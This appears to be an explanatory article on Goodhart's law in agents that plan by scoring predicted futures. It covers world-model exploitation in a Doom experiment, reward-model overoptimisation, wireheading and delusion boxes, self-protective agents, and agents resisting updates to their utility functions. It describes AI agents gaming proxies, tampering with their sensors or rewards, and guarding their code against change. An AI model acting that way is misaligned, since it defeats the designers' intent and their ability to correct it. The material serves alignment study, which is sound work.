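# Goodhart's Law in Agents That Optimise Predicted Futures

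## Agents that choose plans by scoring predicted futures

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it for control. The economist Charles Goodhart stated it in 1975 about monetary policy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised a shorter wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is relevant to any agent, human or artificial, that chooses actions using a proxy for what someone wants.

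Some agents plan by predicting the state that each course of action would lead to, scoring the predicted states, and taking the course with the highest score. Errors in the prediction, the scoring function, or both can make an option's score too high, and searching for high scores tends to select such options.

### A learned copy of a video game

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built an agent for a scenario of the shooting game Doom in which it has to dodge fireballs shot by monsters across a room. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, and the task counts as solved at an average above 750.

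Ha and Schmidhuber trained the agent in a learned copy of the game. They first recorded 10,000 rounds played by a policy that acted at random, then trained a neural network to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second network learned to use the current frame, the action and a memory of earlier frames to predict the next compressed frame and whether the agent would be dead in it. An evolutionary search then adjusted the 1,088 parameters of a small controller so that it survived as long as possible in the copy. According to *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of the paper, the controller never trained in the real game, which was used only for the random-play recordings and the final test.

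In early runs, the controller found a way of moving that kept the modelled monsters from firing at all in some rounds. When a fireball did start to form, the agent's movements extinguished it. These tricks don't work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber gave two reasons for the behaviour. The controller reached states unlike those in the recordings, and the model's predictions were wrong in those states. The controller also had access to the model's internal memory, which is like letting a player see and manipulate the internals of the game engine. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

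They tried to fix this by making the copy noisier. A temperature setting controls how much randomness goes into each predicted frame, and they trained controllers at five temperatures. The figures are average survival times, with the spread between rounds.

| Temperature | Survival in the model | Survival in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
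| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best entry on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controller scored almost perfectly in the model and slightly worse than random play in the game. The row for 0.10 is weaker evidence of cheating than it looks, because the modelled monsters never fired at that temperature, whatever the agent did. Any controller would have scored close to the maximum, so the search had nothing to exploit.

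At a temperature of 1.15, the agent scored higher in the real game than in the model, because the added noise had made the model harder than the real game. More noise than that made the model too hard to learn from. Ha and Schmidhuber treated temperature as something to tune, but tuning it requires scores from the real game. Scores inside the model fall steadily as temperature rises, so someone who saw only those scores would have picked 0.10.

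### The agent and its two errors

These agents use a *world model* to predict what state will follow from a given state and action. Feeding a whole *plan* (a sequence of actions) through the world model gives a *predicted state*, which may describe the world, the agent or both. The *proxy utility* assigns that state a score. The *planner* searches for a plan whose predicted state scores well, and the agent carries out that plan. Selection works the same way in the Doom experiment, except that the search ran over policies, which are rules giving an action in every state, and finished before play began.

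Write ŝ for the predicted state of a plan, s for the state that really follows, U for the proxy utility and V for the intended utility, meaning what the designers actually wanted. The gap between what the agent expects and what the designers get splits exactly in two:

U(ŝ) − V(s) = [U(ŝ) − U(s)] + [U(s) − V(s)]

The first bracket is the *prediction error*, the difference in score when the same scoring function is applied to the predicted state and the real state. The second is the *proxy error*, the difference in score when two scoring functions are applied to the same real state.

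Suppose an agent runs a greenhouse and scores plans by predicted leaf area, but its owner wants edible crop. The agent picks a plan with a predicted score of 90. The actual leaf area scores 70, and the crop is worth 55 to the owner on the same scale. The gap of 35 is a prediction error of 20 plus a proxy error of 15. In Doom, the score was survival time in both the model and the game, so the whole gap was prediction error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes a similar distinction for trained AI systems in general: the system does not fully satisfy its stated objective, and that objective is at best a proxy for the true one.

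The equation can be rearranged to give a plan's score as its true value plus its prediction error plus its proxy error. Search makes matters worse because the planner sees only this total. If two plans have the same true value, it chooses the one with the larger sum of errors. It will even choose a worse plan over a better one if the worse plan's errors are larger by more than the difference in true value. This can happen without the agent knowing that the errors exist. When the errors are in the world model, the result is *model exploitation*, which means choosing a plan or policy that does well in the world model because the model is wrong about it.

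### Picking the best of many plans

The damage from selecting plans by score depends on how the errors are distributed. In the mildest case, plans have true values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score adds an independent, normally distributed error with the same standard deviation. Scores then have a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41.

The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring of 100 plans scores about 3.55. True value and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average half of any score is true value, and the chosen plan has a true value of about 1.77. With 10,000 plans, the best score is about 5.45 and the chosen plan's true value is about 2.72.

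The disappointment has grown from 1.77 to 2.72, but the true value has grown by the same amount. An agent of this kind should keep searching if search takes little compute, but it should stop treating its own forecasts as accurate.

Prediction error and proxy error inflate the chosen plan's score in proportion to their variances. If they are independent and each accounts for half of the error variance, each adds about 0.89 to the score of the best of 100 plans. Perfecting the world model without changing the proxy would raise the chosen plan's true value from 1.77 to about 2.05, and removing both errors would raise it to 2.51.

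*Photons = Tokens* (2026), which compares Goodhart's law with physical limits on measurement, explains that the expected gain in score grows roughly as the square root of 2 ln N when the number of plans N is large. A share ρ² of that gain is real improvement, where ρ is the correlation between score and true value. In the example, ρ² is one half for any number of plans.

Statisticians call this effect the optimiser's curse, and in principle it can be corrected. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, points out that a Bayesian estimate removes the predictable disappointment. Here the Bayesian estimate is half of each plan's score. Halving every score makes the forecast accurate on average but doesn't change which plan the agent chooses, because the scores stay in the same order.

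In other cases the correction also improves the choice. If the error is always +10 or −10 with even odds, and true values vary by about 1, an estimator that knows this can work out which error occurred and subtract it. According to the survey, though, Bayesian estimates often require too much computation, and they can be trusted only if the agent's prior assumptions include something close to the truth.

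### When very large errors are not so rare

Under a normal distribution, an error more than five standard deviations above the mean occurs about once in 3.5 million draws. Under a distribution with a heavier tail, such as a power law, the chance of an error larger than x shrinks only as some power of x, so huge errors keep appearing as the agent searches more plans.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses the case where an option's score equals its true value plus independent error. With normal errors, the Goodhart effect is very weak. The correlation between score and true value among the top-scoring options goes to zero, but extremely slowly. With true values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and exponentially distributed errors, stronger selection helps up to a point and then makes no further difference. With power-law errors, stronger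 selection first raises the true value of the selected options, then lowers it back to the average of all options.

The fall occurs because a plan with low true value needs a larger error to pass a high cut-off than a plan with high true value does. Under a power law, the larger the error a plan needed, the further it tends to overshoot the cut-off. Among the plans that pass, a higher score is therefore a sign of lower true value. For example, if the density of the error falls off as x to the power −3.5 and the cut-off is 10, passing plans with a true value of 1 score 16.0 on average, and passing plans with a true value of 0 score 16.7.

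A high overall correlation between score and true value offers little protection when the errors are heavy-tailed. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb, a correlation of 0.99 does not justify selecting more strictly than the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of about 0.99995. The problem is less severe if true values are also heavy-tailed. If their tail is heavier than that of the errors, extreme scores mostly come from extremely good options and the proxy stays reliable.

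El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation of a recommender system is close to the planning case, because the error is in a prediction about a person. The simulated user's taste drifts towards whatever the system has already shown, and the measure used to select an algorithm underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. Yet the algorithm with the best predicted result (61,099) delivered only 986, while the best one available would have delivered 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the example suggestive rather than compelling, which seems right for a model with one adjustable parameter.

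These problems get worse if the errors depend on the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error has zero mean and the same variance at every true value, yet selection drives the expected true value towards minus infinity. Worse options have heavier-tailed errors in this case, so the most extreme scores come from the worst options.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) treats dependence between value and error more generally. When the two are jointly normal and value varies more than error, true value rises with the score at a rate that depends on their covariance. If value has variance 2, error has variance 1 and the covariance is zero, about two thirds of a very high score is true value. A covariance of +0.5 lowers that share to 0.625, and one of −0.5 raises it to 0.75. The paper calls this outcome *benign*, meaning that true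 value keeps rising even though the proxy becomes less and less informative at high scores.

Their heavy-tailed example ends badly. Low true values go with large errors, and the expected value of the selected options sinks to its minimum, zero. It sinks faster when the tail of the error is *lighter*, which goes against the simple rule that heavier tails are worse. So the shape of the error distribution does not settle the matter without knowing how error and value are coupled. (The word "strong" shifts between the two papers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use it when more selection lowers the true value, Majka and El-Mhamdi when the true value goes to its minimum.)

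*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and a reward model (a learned scoring function) picks one. The paper proves results about what happens as N grows when true values have an upper limit.

| Error in the score | True value of the selected answer |
|---|---|
| Normal | Rises towards the maximum |
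| Laplace (exponential tails on both sides) | Rises to a plateau below the maximum |
| Student-t and other heavy tails | Returns to the unselected average |
| Normal, with the largest variance at low true values | Can end below the average |

The explanation depends on how likely a large error is to be slightly larger still. If errors are normally distributed, each further increase is less likely than the one before, so an extreme score is more likely to reflect high true value than a large error. If errors are heavy-tailed, a large error is almost as likely to be slightly larger, and an extreme score ends up carrying no information about true value.

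Testing may not reveal which case applies. Gui and colleagues showed that a selection among N candidates depends almost entirely on the top 1/N of the score range. A defect confined to the top ten-thousandth can change the expected value of the best of 100 candidates by at most 1 per cent of the full range of values, but a search over 10,000 candidates is likely to encounter it. In their simulations with Student-t errors with 30 degrees of freedom (close to normal), value did not decline up to N = 512, though their theorem implies that it must eventually.

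Failures were rare with real reward models. Public pools of 32 answers per question, covering several subjects, showed few declines, all in code generation. A separate test on mathematics problems produced one clear failure, with a reward model that was given the answers but not the questions. Its selections were best at N = 4, and by N = 256 the share of correct answers had dropped by about 6 percentage points. These pools are small compared with the number of plans a long search can cover. The only error in them is proxy error, because the reward model scores a finished answer and nothing has to be predicted.

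The method of optimisation also matters. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) gives a bound for best-of-N selection when the reward's tail is heavier than exponential but thinner than a power law. With such rewards, best-of-N avoids the severe failures that are possible when reinforcement learning only penalises departure from a starting policy.

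### Four variants of Goodhart's law

A separate literature covers the sources of these errors rather than the tails of their distribution. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, all of which can affect the greenhouse agent.

The worked example shows *regressional* Goodhart, in which selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal. The greenhouse agent picks the highest-scoring of 10,000 watering schedules, and part of that score comes from a forecast that happened to be too high. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure. The Bayesian correction is consistent with this because it fixes the forecast but leaves the measure as inexact as before.

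*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when high scores lie in conditions unlike those in which the relationship between measure and goal was observed. Suppose the greenhouse records cover temperatures from 15 to 30 degrees, and growth rises with temperature throughout. A plan to heat the greenhouse to 45 degrees would get an excellent predicted score but kill the plants. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The learned relationship may be a simplification that was good enough within the observed range, or the world may follow different rules outside it. On Ha and Schmidhuber's account, the Doom agent is an example of this variant because it sought out states unlike the model's training data (out-of-distribution states).

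In *causal* Goodhart, the correlation is real, but acting on it does not produce the goal. The growers who made the records opened the vents on sunny days, so open vents were correlated with growth. The agent now plans to open them on dull days and wrongly predicts growth. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example for language models. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a reward model may learn to score length, and selection then yields longer answers that are no better. The agent's own actions can also break a relationship it has understood correctly. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a windmill builder relies on a model of wind speed, but a large number of windmills slows the wind.

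*Adversarial* Goodhart needs another agent with goals of its own. For example, a seedling supplier might learn that the greenhouse agent buys by height on delivery day, and force its stock to grow tall and weak. *Embedded Agency* argues that the adversary can also come from within, because a large enough space of plans is bound to contain some that amount to adversarial strategies. The 2022 study of reward models was not expected to show this variant, because its models were too weak for such strategies, and it warned against extrapolating its results to stronger ones.

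According to *Embedded Agency*, the variants tend to appear in a rough order as optimisation grows stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. A system that has coped with one variant under weak search may still fail because of another under stronger search.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, objects that the classification's "adversarial" category is too broad to be useful and that its "regressional" category does not sound like anything the original law was about. The worked example supports the second objection. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy, but in the example a plan with twice the score is still worth twice as much on average, however high the score.

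The results on heavy tails complicate the division in a different way. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model of the regressional case, the proxy is the true value plus normal noise. If the noise follows a power law instead, the true value rises and then falls as the proxy is optimised harder, even without a change of conditions, a confusion about causes or an adversary.

### Where the proposed remedies differ

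Proposals for preventing the failure differ over which part of the agent to change. Some researchers think the fault lies in scoring a signal, such as a reward the agent receives. They would define utility on the modelled world instead, so that the agent gains nothing from *wireheading*, which means raising its own reward or evaluation signal without bringing about what the signal was meant to measure. This is harder when the predictions include the agent itself, since a plan can change the agent's future goals. Other researchers accept that the score will be wrong somewhere and restrict how the planner uses it. They would confine the planner to a *constraint set* of allowed states or plans, have it score each plan by a low estimate of its value (*pessimism*), or stop it from searching for the single best plan. A more radical position is that an agent should not aim at high evaluations at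 all. By contrast, some hope that a better world model or a better proxy would remove the problem, though theorems limit how much such improvements can help. Experiments on planners have also tested whether looking further ahead makes plans worse.

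## The view that utility should be defined on the modelled world

The simplest proxy utilities score an agent's sensor readings. A reinforcement-learning agent, for instance, maximises a reward signal that arrives with its other observations. Such an agent can raise its score by improving the world or by interfering with the signal. Some researchers propose removing the second option by applying the utility function to the state of the world that the agent infers.

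Suppose a camera measures leaf area in the greenhouse, and the agent's score is the camera's reading. The agent could hang a photograph of dense foliage in front of the lens. It would predict a high reading and get one, so there would be no prediction error. The whole gap between the score and the intended value would be proxy error. A more accurate world model would not reduce that gap, and might make it easier for the agent to find the trick.

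### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), asked which kinds of agent would play such tricks. Their agents are variations on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent. Each one considers every computable environment that fits its history, weights these environments by their prior probability, and takes the action with the highest expected future utility. No computer could run such an agent, but it is useful for studying how a utility function affects behaviour when the agent's abilities don't limit it.

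The *delusion box* sits between the world and the agent's sensors. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, an ordinary action that affects the world and a program for the box. The box runs the program on each observation from the world and passes the result to the agent. At the start, it passes observations on unchanged.

The reinforcement-learning agent maximises its total reward over a fixed number of future steps, with each reward between 0 and 1. It can program the box to replace every reward with 1, but at first it may doubt that the box exists. Let p be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists but goes unused. The agent expects at least p per step from using the box, and at most p·r̄ + (1 − p) from not using it, even if every world without a box gives full reward. It therefore starts using the box by the time p exceeds 1/(2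 − r̄), which is about 0.67 if r̄ is 0.5 and about 0.91 if r̄ is 0.9. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to reach the certainty it needs.

The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 only the first time its observations satisfy its goal, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the goal takes 3 steps, and reaching the goal in the world takes 10. The box is the better choice if the agent assigns a probability of more than 1 in 128 to the box existing.

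The prediction-seeking agent gets utility for each observation it predicts correctly. It uses the box to feed itself a predictable sequence, because it might mispredict observations from the real world.

The knowledge-seeking agent maximises the number of possible environments that its observations rule out, weighted by their probability. The output of a program it wrote for the box reveals nothing about the world behind the box, so the agent has a reason not to alter its observations. Ring and Orseau argued this only for an ideal version that already predicts the effects of its actions correctly, and concluded only that this version would not use the box consistently. They presented all these results as "statements" supported by "arguments", not as theorems.

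The box affects the three deluded agents unequally. The reinforcement-learning agent can overwrite its reward and still see everything else, but the other two have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the real environment.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code, so even a deluded agent has a reason to protect itself. In a simplified case, the only program that could replace the reinforcement-learning agent is one that always receives a reward of 0. The ideal agent then gets full reward exactly when its code is intact, so it acts as if its only aim were to survive. The prediction-seeking agent behaves similarly but faces a dilemma, because watching for threats exposes it to observations it can't predict. The goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the delusion box. The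 knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, but survival alone does not give it utility.

Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. This would be very restrictive, since people mostly want machines to do things other than acquire knowledge.

### Inferring a model, then computing utility from it

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) looked for a remedy that would suit agents with many different goals. He started from his own motives, such as his concern for his dogs' wellbeing. He could not see the dogs but believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he judged their wellbeing from a mental model he had inferred from observations. A delusion that made him lose track of the dogs would therefore work against what he cared about.

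Hibbard's agent computes utility in two steps. It first infers a world model from its history h, the record of all its actions and observations. It chooses the program q with the largest value of

P(h | q) · ρ(q)

Here P(h | q) is the probability that program q produces the recorded observations in response to the recorded actions. The prior ρ(q) is 2^(−|q|), where |q| is the program's length, so shorter programs get more weight. The symbol q₀ denotes the chosen model.

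The second step computes the utility of the history from the model's internal states:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q₀) · u_q₀(h, z)

Each z is one possible history of those internal states, such as how ripe the crop was at each step. Many histories can fit the same observations, because sensors show only part of the world and the model includes chance. P(z | h, q₀) is the probability of z given the agent's history and model, and u_q₀(h, z) is the utility if z happened, so the sum is an expected utility. If the greenhouse agent's history makes it 80 per cent likely that the crop is ripe, and a ripe crop is worth 1 and an unripe one 0, then u(h) is 0.8.

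The actions in h matter as much as the observations. If an agent hangs a photograph in front of its camera, h records that action, so a good model will treat the camera's later readings as uninformative about the crop, and the photograph will not raise the probability that the crop is ripe.

The simpler of Hibbard's two examples has an environment variable s that is either true or false. It takes a new random value every fourth step and keeps that value in between. The agent controls three variables of its own:

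- a is its guess about the next value of s.
- b switches the delusion box on or off.
- c is what the agent sees when the box is on.

When the box is off, the agent observes s. Its utility is 1 if its guess from the previous step equals "the environment variable that is observed", and 0 otherwise.

The agent has to match this phrase to part of a model it has yet to learn, so it begins with a training period in which a different utility function makes it explore. It learns that what it sees and what is there are separate variables. If it switches the box on for a step or two and then off again, its observation returns to the earlier value, so something outside the agent must have stored that value. Once the agent can match the phrase to s, it switches to its permanent utility function.

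With the box off, the agent guesses correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, so its average utility is (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it keeps the box on, it loses track of s and averages 0.5, so it does better without permanent delusion. If the utility function compared the guess with the observation instead of with s, the agent could set c equal to its previous guess and score 1 on every step.

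The comparison between 0.875 and 0.5 leaves out occasional use of the box. The agent only has to look at s on the step when it changes, and could delude itself on the other three steps without losing any utility. Hibbard's more elaborate example rules this out by giving the world a 1 per cent chance per step of departing from its regular cycle, so the agent loses some accuracy with every missed observation.

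He acknowledged that in a fully deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing from further observation, and that two examples do not prove anything about a broad class of agents. But the reasoning seems general enough, since an agent that needs information to act well on the world has a reason to protect its sources.

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* assumes that the advanced AI systems it discusses have a utility function over states of affairs. It contrasts these systems with reinforcement-learning agents that might hijack their own reward.

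### A theorem and a counterexample

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives a simple formal version of Hibbard's argument. It splits the state of the world into an *inner state*, which covers everything except tampering with the agent's reward signal, and a *delusion function*, which describes how that tampering changes the signal. For a chess-playing agent, the inner state includes the board. The delusion function leaves the signal unchanged if the sensor is working properly, but might turn every signal into 1 if the sensor has been hacked.

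Suppose that the utility function u depends only on the inner state, written š. Then the expected utility of an action a is

V(a) = Σ_š B(š | a) · u(š)

where B(š | a) is the agent's probability that the action leads to š. The proof takes a few lines. The full calculation sums over inner states and delusion functions together, but the utility is the same for every delusion function, so these drop out. An agent that gets 1 for a winning board and −1 for a losing one gains nothing by hacking its sensor.

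The theorem follows almost directly from its assumption, and Everitt and Hutter's counterexample shows how much that assumption matters. They let u′ be an undistorted evaluation of the state and defined the agent's utility as the delusion function applied to u′. This utility is a valid function of the state of the world, since the agent's sensor is part of the world. But it is highest in states where the sensor turns every evaluation into 1, so the agent hacks its sensor. Defining utility on the modelled world instead of on observations is therefore insufficient if the model includes the agent's instruments and the utility function depends on their readings.

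If tampering can change the utility of any inner state by at most ε, it can add at most ε to an action's expected utility, so a small amount of weight does little harm. An agent would still tamper if no other action were better, but it would give up little to do so.

The theorem is weaker than Hibbard's argument in one respect. It covers a single action followed by a single reward, so the agent has no later decisions that would suffer from bad information. It removes the agent's incentive to delude itself but gives it no incentive to avoid doing so, and Everitt and Hutter noted that an agent might still delude itself by accident. Hibbard's agent acts repeatedly, so losing accurate information about the world would make its later decisions worse. Hibbard told Everitt and Hutter privately that his utility functions were different in spirit from theirs, though they thought a similar argument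 applied to both.

### When the model is wrong

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, conceded that errors in an agent's world model cause errors in a utility function computed from it. He thought there was no better option, because an agent has no direct access to the state of the world.

He replied, first in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013), that inaccurate models also cause serious failures much simpler than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair, and his utility function has nothing to do with that accident.

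Any agent that plans with a bad model is in danger, but the pistol example describes only an unlucky mistake. Search selects for such mistakes, as it did in the Doom experiment.

The same thing could happen with the delusion box. Suppose too little training had left Hibbard's agent with a model in which c sets s itself, and not just what the agent sees. The agent would predict that it could make s match its guess on every step, so it would keep the box on, expecting a utility of 1 but averaging 0.5. The proxy is correct, but the agent makes the same choice as one whose utility depends only on its observations. Its failure is now a prediction error, which makes this model exploitation. Model-based utility protects an agent from delusion only if its model represents the delusion correctly.

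### Finding the right variable

The specification in Hibbard's example happened to match exactly one variable. He distinguished three situations. In chess, the designer knows the whole environment and can write the utility function in terms of a ready-made model. In the physical world, the designer knows something about the environment and can describe what the agent should look for, using text, images, sounds or measurements. If the designer knows nothing about the environment, a model-based utility function is impossible. Hibbard argued that any other kind of utility function would also have trouble in this third situation, because knowing that a reward signal accurately indicates what the agent should do is already significant knowledge.

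Hibbard gave the example of an agent whose utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy. The agent has to recognise both John Smith and his health in its learned model. Hibbard assumed that algorithms for this matching would exist and did not discuss how they would work. If nothing in the model fits the description, the agent fails or keeps learning until something does.

Everitt and Hutter thought the main drawback of this approach was that somebody has to write the utility function by hand. This is difficult if the task is as vague as making people happy, and harder still if the designers can't interpret the agent's representation of the world, as with a neural network.

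Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argued that the difficulty is more fundamental than writing a good description. The post is about an AI that tries to serve a person's values, and is not a criticism of Hibbard. People's values mostly concern *latent variables*, things they infer rather than observe directly, such as whether someone else is really happy. A person can want people he will never meet to be happy, whether or not he finds out that they are. But these variables belong to his model of the world, and some may correspond to nothing real. If he values the happiness of ghosts, for example, it is unclear what an AI should do for him.

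The *pointers problem* is to work out which things in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" should mean. An AI that adopts the person's model may predict badly, but if it uses a better model of its own, the quantities the person cares about may not be defined in it. Wentworth saw some reason for optimism, because the concept of a tree picks out a pattern that helps to predict things all over the Earth, and even an alien with a very different model could recognise that pattern.

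Asking people to judge outcomes does not avoid the problem. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person ranks a world low if the pictures include news coverage of mass graves, but doesn't notice killings that the pictures don't show. The AI may then learn that mass killings should stay out of the news.

A mismatch of this kind could defeat Hibbard's remedy without any sign of failure. Suppose the greenhouse agent's designers specify "ripe crop" with a thousand labelled photographs. One variable in the learned model represents how ripe the crop is, and another represents how it looks to the camera. Both match the labels on all the photographs. If the specification attaches to the second variable, the utility function is formally about the modelled world, but the agent will still hang a picture in front of the camera.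 A bad match could therefore produce by accident the kind of utility function that Everitt and Hutter deliberately constructed as a counterexample.

They proposed that the agent should learn its utility function from rewards, which it would treat as evidence about what is valuable. This creates a new problem, because the agent can have an incentive to tamper with the evidence. In one of their examples, a chess agent can reach a neutral position or lose. It considers two possible utility functions, both of which value the neutral position at 0. The first has a probability of 2/3 and values losing at −1, while the second has a probability of 1/3 and values losing at +1. If the agent loses and fixes its reward signal at 1, the evidence will point to the second function with certainty. The agent therefore expects a utility of 1 from losing and prefers it to the neutral position.

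Everitt and Hutter prevented this by allowing an action only if the probabilities of the rewards the agent expects to observe afterwards match those implied by its current beliefs about utility. Fixing the signal at 1 fails this test. Under the restriction, losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent chooses the neutral position. In their toy world of 20 states, a reward-maximising agent always chose a state with a hacked signal, whereas under most settings the restricted agent could choose only states where the signal was not hacked.

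The designers still have to supply the initial probabilities over utility functions, and Everitt and Hutter left open how to do so reliably. The utility function from their counterexample, which values the signal after tampering, is especially troublesome because it is consistent with every reward the agent could observe, so no evidence will rule it out. Everitt and Hutter suggested that such functions might have too little prior probability to affect the agent's choices.

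### When the agent replaces its model

Even a utility function that refers to the right variable may stop making sense when the agent learns more. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function refers to the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all, it can no longer tell how good a state is. De Blanc called this an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is the set of states or objects that a model contains.

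A utility function over observations remains defined when the agent's model changes, because the agent's possible observations stay the same. De Blanc rejected this solution because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes that designers want to see in the world, and an agent may manipulate the signal.

He proposed translating the utility function instead. Let U₀ be the utility function on the old model's states. For each state x of the new model, a map φ gives the probability that x corresponds to each old state y. The new utility is then

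U₁(x) = Σ_y φ(y | x) · U₀(y)

To find φ, de Blanc looked for a pair of maps, one from new states to old and one from old states to new, that would let either model be used to approximate the other. If an agent translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same answer as it would from the new model directly. The two models' predictions of what the agent will observe should also match. De Blanc measured the disagreement with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and used a computer to search for the maps that minimised it.

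He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best of ten searches matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one, the second position with the second, and the fourth with the third. It split the middle position almost equally between the two old interior positions. The translated utility was 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, which preserves the original goal.

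The method translates other goals less exactly. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second of the four positions, the same map would give a utility of 1 to the second of the five and about 0.5 to the middle one. This is a reasonable compromise, but nothing in the original goal implies that it is correct. De Blanc described the method as ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states and is too slow for large ones.

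A review published beneath Wentworth's post pointed out that the two problems are similar, since de Blanc's agent has to translate from its old model to its new one and Wentworth's AI has to translate from a person's model to its own. The reviewer suggested defining utility on a fixed, loose description of the world and restricting the agent to more detailed models that come with a map back to that description. The description would have to be loose enough to fit whatever the agent might discover. The proposal also leaves open what the agent should learn when two models predict the same observations but differ in the underlying states.

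In Hibbard's scheme, the specification stays the same and the agent matches it afresh to each model it learns, rather than translating utility between models. He expected the matches to change as the model improved, and thought people's motives work similarly. An early mistake need not be permanent, whereas de Blanc's method carries the old utility function forward, mistakes included. But Hibbard's agent has to match the specification to the right variable every time. The agent in de Blanc's example would need a description of temperature that still let it identify temperature in a quantum model.

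In his 2015 book, Hibbard argued that an agent should keep updating its utility function as its model improves, because any version computed from limited experience only approximates what the designers intended. He also saw that the agent might resist these updates, since an agent that judges plans by its current utility function may calculate that removing them would raise its score. One of his proposals was to have a first agent observe people and build a model of the world without acting in it, and a second agent then use that model to act.

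## Predictions that include the agent itself

An agent may resist updates to its utility function because its plans can affect that function, as well as its memory, its world model and the program that picks its actions. Standard theories of rational choice leave out these effects on the agent itself. *Embedded Agency* compares the agent in those theories to someone playing a video game, who influences the game only through the controller and never has to think about his own brain. A robot is made of the same kind of parts as its surroundings, so a plan that changes the surroundings can also change the robot.

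### Four things a utility function can score

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, a forum post, draws a boundary between an agent and its environment. It distinguishes environmental states outside the boundary, internal states inside it, observations that pass inwards, and actions that pass outwards. A utility function can score any of these, or a mixture. The table pairs the post's example agents with greenhouse versions and shows how each greenhouse agent could score well without growing the crop its owner wants.

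| Utility over | Example agent | Greenhouse version | High score without the intended result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental states | Maximises the number of paperclips | Total weight of the tomatoes | Grows heavy, watery tomatoes that nobody wants to eat |
| Observations | Builds itself a perfect virtual reality | Leaf area in the camera image | Hangs a photograph in front of the camera |
| Actions | Values only twitching | Number of times it opens the water valve | Keeps opening the valve and drowns the plants |
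| Internal states | Values only being happy | A number in its memory that records how ripe the crop is | Writes a higher number into its memory |

Only the agent in the last row has to change itself, though it may also tamper with its camera, because observations affect what it stores in memory. An agent that values observations usually has no reason to touch its internal states. The post calls both agents wireheaders. Whether an agent that values only twitching is also a wireheader depends on its designers' intentions. It is one if they used twitching as a sign of something else, but not if twitching was all they wanted. The post instead argues that neither answer is reasonable and concludes that the concept is confused.

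An agent's behaviour rarely shows whether its utility function is over states of the world or over its own observations. In the post's example, Alice refuses to enter a perfect virtual reality. The simplest explanation is that she values the state of the world, but her refusal also fits a utility function over observations that gives a terrible score to seeing herself enter the simulation. An agent that values observations acts just like one that values the environment as long as it doesn't know that it can fool its sensors, so its good behaviour in tests may end when it finds out.

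### Predicting a score or giving one

Suppose the number in the greenhouse agent's memory is 40 out of 100. The agent could write 100 into memory, or it could tend the crop until its ripeness reaches 80. If it scores each plan by the number it predicts its memory will hold, the first plan scores 100 and the second 80. If it instead applies its present scoring function to the predicted crop, the first plan scores 40 and the second 80. The predicted futures are the same in both cases, but the agent has a reason to alter its memory only in the first case.

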